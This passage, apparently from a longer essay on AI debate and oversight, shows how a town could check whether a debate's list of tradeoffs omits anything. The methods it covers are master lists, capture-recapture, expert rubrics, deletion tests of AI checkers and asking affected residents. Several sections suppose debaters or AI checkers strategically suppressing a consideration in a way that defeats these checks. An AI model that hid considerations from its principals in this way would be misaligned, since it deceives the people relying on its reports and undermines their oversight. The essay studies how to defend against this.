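Experiments suggest that judging what is necessary is harder than checking facts. When Ryu and colleagues compared possible graders with stronger models, they found close agreement on whether sentences were correct but only moderate agreement on whether they were necessary. Those graders had a rubric, which a judge deciding whether a town should care about its fishery does not have.

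Debaters can argue about the factual part of the question. In the flood example, plan A beats doing nothing by 3 if we ignore the fishery, so the fishery changes the best choice for anyone who values it at more than 3. Alice and Bob can dispute this threshold by arguing about construction costs or flood damage, without deciding the fishery's value. The judge can then put the fishery on the list with the threshold and let the town decide what it is worth.

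But almost any consideration would change the choice of someone who cared about it enough. To keep the list short, the judge has to decide which valuations are reasonable, which is itself a value judgement. Nadine Montgomery's obstetrician made such a judgement when she decided that the risk of a difficult birth was not worth mentioning.

The principal could rule on disputed items personally, but would then have to read all of them, including the trivial ones the judge was supposed to filter out. Training needs a very large number of rulings, so a model would have to predict how principals would rule. If most of the examples came from towns that cared little about fishing, the debaters would learn that fisheries are not worth listing, and a town that depended on fishing would get a list that left them out.

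## Checking whether a list of tradeoffs is adequate

Suppose the town has debated flood defences and now has a list of tradeoffs to read before it chooses. The list is adequate if no missing item, alone or together with others, would change the town's choice.

An adequate list can be far from complete. The town values plan A at 10, plan B at 9 and doing nothing at 7. If the list leaves out ten drawbacks that both plans share, worth 0.2 each, plan A is really worth 8 and is still the best option. If the list leaves out only the fishery, which is worth 4, the town makes the wrong choice. Leaving out three shared harms worth 1.5 each would also make the list inadequate, even though no single one of them would change the choice.

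Coverage is therefore a poor guide to adequacy unless it weights each item by importance. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) scores gaps in medical records from 0 to 5. A gap gets a 5 if leaving it open could harm the patient or make the record materially wrong, and a 2 if filling it would only make the record more complete. Many automatic measures ignore this difference. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), automated completeness scores for medical chatbots were only weakly related to how serious clinicians judged the omissions to be. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a study by Ismail and colleagues in which models covered most low-stakes administrative points but often left out urgent ones, such as the need for emergency care.

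The town can work out in advance how big a missing item would have to be to change its decision. The fishery's threshold of 3 applies to any harm that both plans share, while a harm that only plan A causes must exceed 1, because plan B would then overtake plan A. But the town can't weigh an item it has never heard of, so it needs indirect evidence about what is missing.

### What people recognise but don't list

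The simplest check is to ask the principal whether the list leaves anything out. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested how well people can name the things they themselves care about. Their experiments had four steps:

1. Business students listed every objective that mattered to them in a decision they knew well.
2. They read a master list of about 30 possible objectives and ticked the relevant ones.
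3. They marked which of the ticked objectives were already on their own lists.
4. They ranked or rated the objectives by importance.

| Decision | Participants | Relevant objectives | Listed unaided | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a business school | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing a business school, with importance ranked a week later | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
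| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In each experiment, people failed to list more than half of the objectives they later called relevant. The missing ones were often important. In the group that ranked their objectives a week later, 35% had not listed the one they put first, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five. The students choosing an internship were making that decision at the time and had a week to think about it. On average, they rated the objectives they had missed 6.8 out of 9 and the ones they had listed 7.4.

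Bond and colleagues think it unlikely that people ticked some objectives just to seem thorough, because people would hardly have rated such objectives as very important. As a check, they asked the internship group to rate mentoring other employees, an objective that nobody had mentioned, and it scored only 2.9.

Experienced executives did no better. Keeney interviewed 12 executives about the goals of a new software company, prompted them with categories such as customers and shareholders, and let them revise their lists afterwards. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the executives agreed that it represented the company's goals. On average, each executive had named 36% of the objectives.

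So if a principal can't think of anything missing, that is little evidence that the list is adequate. People are much better at recognising what matters to them than recalling it, so a more useful test is to have the principal write a list of concerns before reading the debate, then tick others on a broad master list. If the debate's list omits any of these concerns, someone should ask how each option performs on it. A couple who tick "quiet" would ask about noise at both houses, and might then learn about the bypass.

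This test is better for finding neglected values than unknown facts. The couple can use it to recognise that they care about quiet, but not to learn that a road is planned. Master lists also have gaps. The first one for business schools left out school rankings and alumni support, which Bond and colleagues added after several participants wrote them in.

Better prompts can help people think of objectives they have missed. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) found that people listed more objectives, of similar quality, when they saw the names of categories. Directly challenging people to do better also worked when they were warned that important objectives were missing.

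### Estimating what is missing from two lists

Biologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many have marks. If most of the second batch is marked, the biologists have probably caught most of the fish. Statisticians call this method capture-recapture.

The town could ask two sources to list considerations without seeing each other's work. Suppose one list has 12 items, the other has 10, and they share 8. The second source found 8 of the first source's 12 items, or two thirds. If it found the same share of all the considerations there are, its 10 items are two thirds of the total, so the total is 15. In general, for lists with n₁ and n₂ items that share m, the estimate is

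n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

The lists contain 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different items, so about one is missing.

The estimate is rough because the lists are so short. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) gives a standard formula for the margin of error and applies it to two ways of searching a sample of 2,000 prediction markets. For the town's lists, the formula gives an upper limit of about 17 considerations, so three could be missing.

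The answer also depends on what counts as the same item. If one list includes "environmental effects" and the other includes "loss of the fishery", somebody has to decide whether they match. If two of the eight matches should not have been counted, the lists share only six items. The estimated total then rises to 20, and the number missing rises from one to four.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies capture-recapture to deaths in the Gaza conflict, lists the assumptions behind the simple formula. Besides correct matching, the total must stay the same during the search, the sources must be independent, and every item must have the same nonzero chance of appearing.

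Considerations are unlikely to meet the last condition, because some are much easier to think of than others. Suppose there are ten obvious considerations that both sources always list, and ten obscure ones that each source has a 10% chance of listing. On average, each list has 11 items and they share 10.1. The formula gives a total of about 12, which is almost exactly how many different items the two lists contain. This implies that almost nothing is missing, although about eight of the twenty considerations are on neither list.

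Software engineers found the same tendency when they used the method to estimate how many defects remained in a document after inspection. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested it on documents with 15 to 29 known defects, which NASA software professionals had inspected separately. The estimates were generally too low, and with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough to be useful. The paper recommends a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others, but with three inspectors even its estimates were typically 27% too low. A town with only two lists should therefore treat the estimate of 15 as a probable minimum.

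Sources with different specialities can cause the opposite error. If an economist and an ecologist each list ten considerations and share only two, the formula gives a total of 50. The small overlap may only mean that they were looking for different things.

### Why shared silence defeats the estimate

Strategic omission is a worse problem than obscure considerations, because a suppressed consideration may have no chance of appearing on either list. Suppose there are 20 considerations and both sources avoid the same five. Their lists still have 12 and 10 items and share 8, so the estimate is still 15, because the overlap is the same as if the five suppressed considerations didn't exist.

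Using copies of one model can make the result look even more reassuring. If two copies produce the same 12 items, the formula estimates a total of 12 × 12 ÷ 12 = 12, which suggests that nothing is missing even though the second list added no information.

Models from different companies may also have similar blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. These studies looked at wrong answers, so they are only indirect evidence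 about omissions.

A test of AI code reviewers is closer to the town's problem, because it counted the flaws they missed. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) gave AI agents 265 code changes, each of which introduced a known security flaw. Grok 4.6 found 207 of the flaws, GLM 5.3 found 198 and Claude Opus 5.5 found 196. If these three had missed flaws independently, only about four flaws would have been missed by all three. But 23 were missed by every agent in the study, although the agents had no obvious reason to hide anything.

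Adding people to the search may help. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of results from people and language models screening research papers for a literature review. Of the 316 papers that proved relevant, seven appeared in only one set of results, and people had found all seven. But the count included only papers that at least one of the original screenings had selected, so the study can't show how many relevant papers they all missed.

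Low overlap is still a useful warning. If two similar sources produce very different lists, both have probably left out a lot, and the town should keep looking. If their lists are nearly the same, the town can't tell whether the lists are complete or the sources share a blind spot. It will learn more from sources with different information and different reasons to speak, such as a model rewarded for raising objections to both plans and a resident who knows the river.

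### Comparing the list with one written by experts

Researchers often measure completeness against a rubric written by experts. For HealthBench (2025), OpenAI's test of medical chatbots, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). Completeness is one of the five qualities HealthBench measures. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that an accurate answer can still be inadequate if it leaves out important steps or risks.

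*MoReBench* (2025) is closer to the town's problem because it uses moral dilemmas with more than one defensible answer. Experts in moral philosophy, 53 in all, wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, and a second expert reviewed the criteria for each dilemma. According to an AI grader, the models' reasoning met an average of 52.7% of the criteria for identifying relevant considerations, with scores ranging from 32.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69.1% for a large Qwen3 model.

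Much of this gap may come from how the researchers asked the question. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, as the philosophers had done. Rubrics from three leading models captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics, while the same models' ordinary answers scored 68.2% to 71.9%. Debaters also write arguments rather than lists, so a principal should ask for a separate list of considerations instead of relying on the transcript.

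A rubric's wording also affects scores. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were more specific than the instructions allowed. After they had AI models rewrite these criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, even though the answers being scored were the same and raised no new considerations.

High scores also need careful interpretation. Rubrics from LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, captured 86.2% of the experts' content, nearly as much as the best model's. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that even small models can identify most of the relevant considerations. The score could also be high because the grader accepted loose matches, a mistake that Mahmoud and colleagues found to be common.

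The models' rubrics contained many points that the experts had left out, but many of these were about how to reason, such as presenting both sides fairly. In 100 dilemmas chosen because the experts seemed to have the most unique points, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in an expert's. The same point could count several times because each dilemma had rubrics from 11 models. On consequences, harms and benefits, the experts had slightly more unique points, 917 to 878. They were also more likely to mention effects on careers, institutions and the public, the kinds of facts a list of tradeoffs needs.

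Whoever writes the rubric decides what counts as a gap. A panel of hydraulic engineers, for example, might write an otherwise excellent rubric for a flood wall without mentioning the fishery. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its physicians gave no transparent reason for ranking one point above another. About three quarters of MoReBench's experts were men, and more than half came from the United States.

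Experts can also be careless about facts they already have. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 medical notes, written by clinicians as reference answers, with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy. The notes came from two collections, and missing facts were the most common problem in the larger one.

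Rubrics are least reliable for new kinds of decisions, because experts know mainly about problems that have come up before. One alternative is to build a rubric from documents about the decision. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested this on legal and business reviews, using a system that searched the documents in several ways, such as going through each contract provision or following each company across different files. On four new tasks, the system found about 87% of the experts' criteria, compared with 78% for a single request to the same model. A new way of searching added 6 to 10 percentage points, while more searching along the same lines added at most 1.5. For the flood decision, separate searches could cover the affected stretches of river, the groups of residents, and the years after construction.

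Karkehabadi and colleagues also showed that a list can easily lose an item after someone has found it. Their system produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task, too many for most readers. When an automatic ranking cut these to 60, only 35% of the experts' criteria remained, although a perfect choice of 60 could have kept 88%. The ranking favoured candidates that resembled many others, so it could easily drop an unusual point. The town should therefore check the long list before anyone shortens it, and then check what was removed.

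### Deleting items to test a checker

The town may ask a person or an AI model to check the list for omissions. If the checker finds none, the town needs to know how often this checker notices omissions. It can find out by deleting known items from good lists and counting how many the checker reports missing. This differs from planting a fact in a debate, which tests whether the debaters will raise it.

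1. Take lists from earlier decisions that people have examined thoroughly.
2. Delete one important item from each of 40 lists, along with any other items that give it away.
3. Mix these with 40 complete lists and give them all to the checker, along with the documents about each decision.
4. Count how often the checker names the deleted item, and how often it reports a gap in a complete list.

Fox and colleagues did this with notes of medical consultations. They deleted a fact from some notes and added or altered a fact in others, then asked AI judges to compare each flawed note with the transcript. Across eight judge designs, notes with an added or altered fact scored lower than their correct versions 79% to 94% of the time. Notes with a missing fact scored lower only 50% to 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. No design was reliably more likely to flag a note with an omission than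 a correct one.

Rewording the question, combining several votes and automatically improving the instructions did not solve the problem. It helped to have the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the flawed notes and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the perfect ones. A cheaper version caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both did badly when the deleted fact also appeared elsewhere in the note.

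Even the improved checkers provide only modest reassurance. Suppose the town thinks there is a 30% chance that its list has an important omission, and a checker with a detection rate of 24.6% finds nothing. The chance of an omission falls only to

(0.30 × 0.754) ÷ (0.30 × 0.754 + 0.70 × 0.973) = 25%.

People may be better at this task. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

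A checker may also do worse on real omissions than on deleted items. Software testing has a similar problem. In the 1970s, Mills proposed adding artificial defects to a program and using the share that testers found to estimate how many real ones remained. Briand and colleagues report that the estimates were inaccurate because artificial defects are much easier to find. *AbsenceBench* (2025), which has models compare a document with a version that has parts missing, cautions that a model that solved the test might still miss subtler omissions, such as missing evidence.

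An experimenter can delete only items that somebody already knows about. The test also measures a checker's ability to find omissions better than its tendency to report them. An AI checker that avoids the same subject as the debaters might restore every deleted item about noise or cost but still leave that subject out. The experimenter should therefore delete some items that the checker might withhold, including harms that all the options share.

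### Asking the people who would bear the costs

People who fish the river care about the fishery itself, so they have a reason to mention it whichever plan wins. They may also know things that aren't in any document, such as where the fish spawn.

Decision makers may not think of these people without help. Keeney's prompts to the 12 software executives he interviewed included society as a category, but only one executive named any objective in it.

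The town should show residents the plans and ask how each one would affect them before showing them the list and asking what it leaves out. If they see the list first, they may think only about the subjects already on it. The town should also ask what both plans would change compared with doing nothing, because residents who are asked which plan is better could overlook harms that the plans share.

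Somebody has to decide whom to ask, and if nobody in the town has heard of the fishery, nobody will think to invite the people who depend on it. A public notice or an open meeting lets people come forward on their own. People who don't know they are affected won't respond, though, and future residents and wildlife need somebody else to speak for them.

Affected people may also exaggerate. A boat owner hoping for compensation might claim that a wall would kill every fish for 20 miles. The town can commission a survey of the river in response without accepting the boat owner's estimate.

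People affected by a decision may still not know what to ask, as Nadine Montgomery's case showed. Diabetic women who had been through a difficult birth could have told her about the risk. Bond and colleagues suggest talking to other people who face the same decision.

### Which omissions each method can find

| Method | Omissions it can find | Omissions it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the principal to tick a master list | Concerns the principal holds but didn't think to mention | Facts the principal has never heard of |
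| Comparing independent lists | Items that one source happened to overlook | Items that all the sources overlook or suppress |
| Comparing with an expert rubric | Known problems in familiar decisions | New problems and concerns the experts don't share |
| Using a checker tested on deleted items | Facts in the documents that the list leaves out | Facts outside the documents or that the checker wants to hide |
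| Asking affected people | Local facts and harms that all the options share | Harms to people who don't know about them or can't speak |

If the town has time for only one check, asking affected people is often best, because it is the most likely to reveal a harm that both debaters had reason to leave out. Checking the list against the documents is better when most of the relevant facts are technical and residents are unlikely to know them.

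### When to stop looking

No search can prove that a list is adequate, so the principal has to decide when to stop. Another search is worthwhile if

q × r × L > C.

Here q is the chance that the list is inadequate, r is the chance that the search would then find what is missing, L is the loss from making the wrong choice, and C is the cost of the search, including any delay.

Suppose the wrong flood plan would cost the town £2 million. The town thinks there is a 10% chance that its list is inadequate, and if it is, a search has a 30% chance of finding the problem. The search is worth 0.10 × 0.30 × £2 million = £60,000. If it costs £40,000, the town should go ahead with the search.

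If the search finds nothing, the chance that the list is inadequate falls to

q × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − q × r),

which is about 7.2%. Another search with the same chance of success is then worth about £43,000, so it is still worthwhile. If that also finds nothing, a further search would be worth only about £31,000, and the town should stop.

This calculation assumes that each search has a 30% chance of finding the problem, even after earlier searches have failed. A repeat of the same search usually has a much lower chance, as Karkehabadi and colleagues' results suggest. If a repeat had only a 5% chance, it would be worth about £7,000 after the first failure, and the town should try a different method.

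An unsuccessful search is informative only if it could have found the missing item. If every search uses a model that suppresses the fishery, r is zero for that omission, and ten unsuccessful searches don't change the probability that the fishery is missing. A simpler rule, such as stopping after two searches that find nothing, could end the process after the first two searches with the fishery still missing.

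A model may also end its list before it has found everything. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested older open models on computer files with different numbers of security flaws. When a file had nine flaws, the models typically reported only three or four.

The town will rarely know q precisely, but it can calculate how large q would have to be to justify a search. If a search costs £40,000 and has a 30% chance of success, and £2 million is at stake, the threshold is 6.7%. If the wrong choice would cost £200 million, the threshold falls to 0.067%, so the town should search unless it is almost certain that the list is adequate. To judge whether 6.7% is realistic, the town can review past decisions and count how often somebody later discovered a fact that would have changed the choice.

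Software teams face the same decision after each inspection. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* proposes points in the inspection process at which a team uses the estimated number of remaining defects to decide what to do next. The town could use similar points, but with a value for q based on several methods, because an estimate from overlapping lists would miss anything that all the sources suppressed.

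The town can also reduce L by making its choice easier to reverse. It could build a short stretch of wall and monitor the fish for two years before building the rest. If the first stretch would cause at most £100,000 of damage, the search is worth only £3,000 at the initial 10% chance of an inadequate list. The town could then build that stretch without searching, and search before committing to the full wall.
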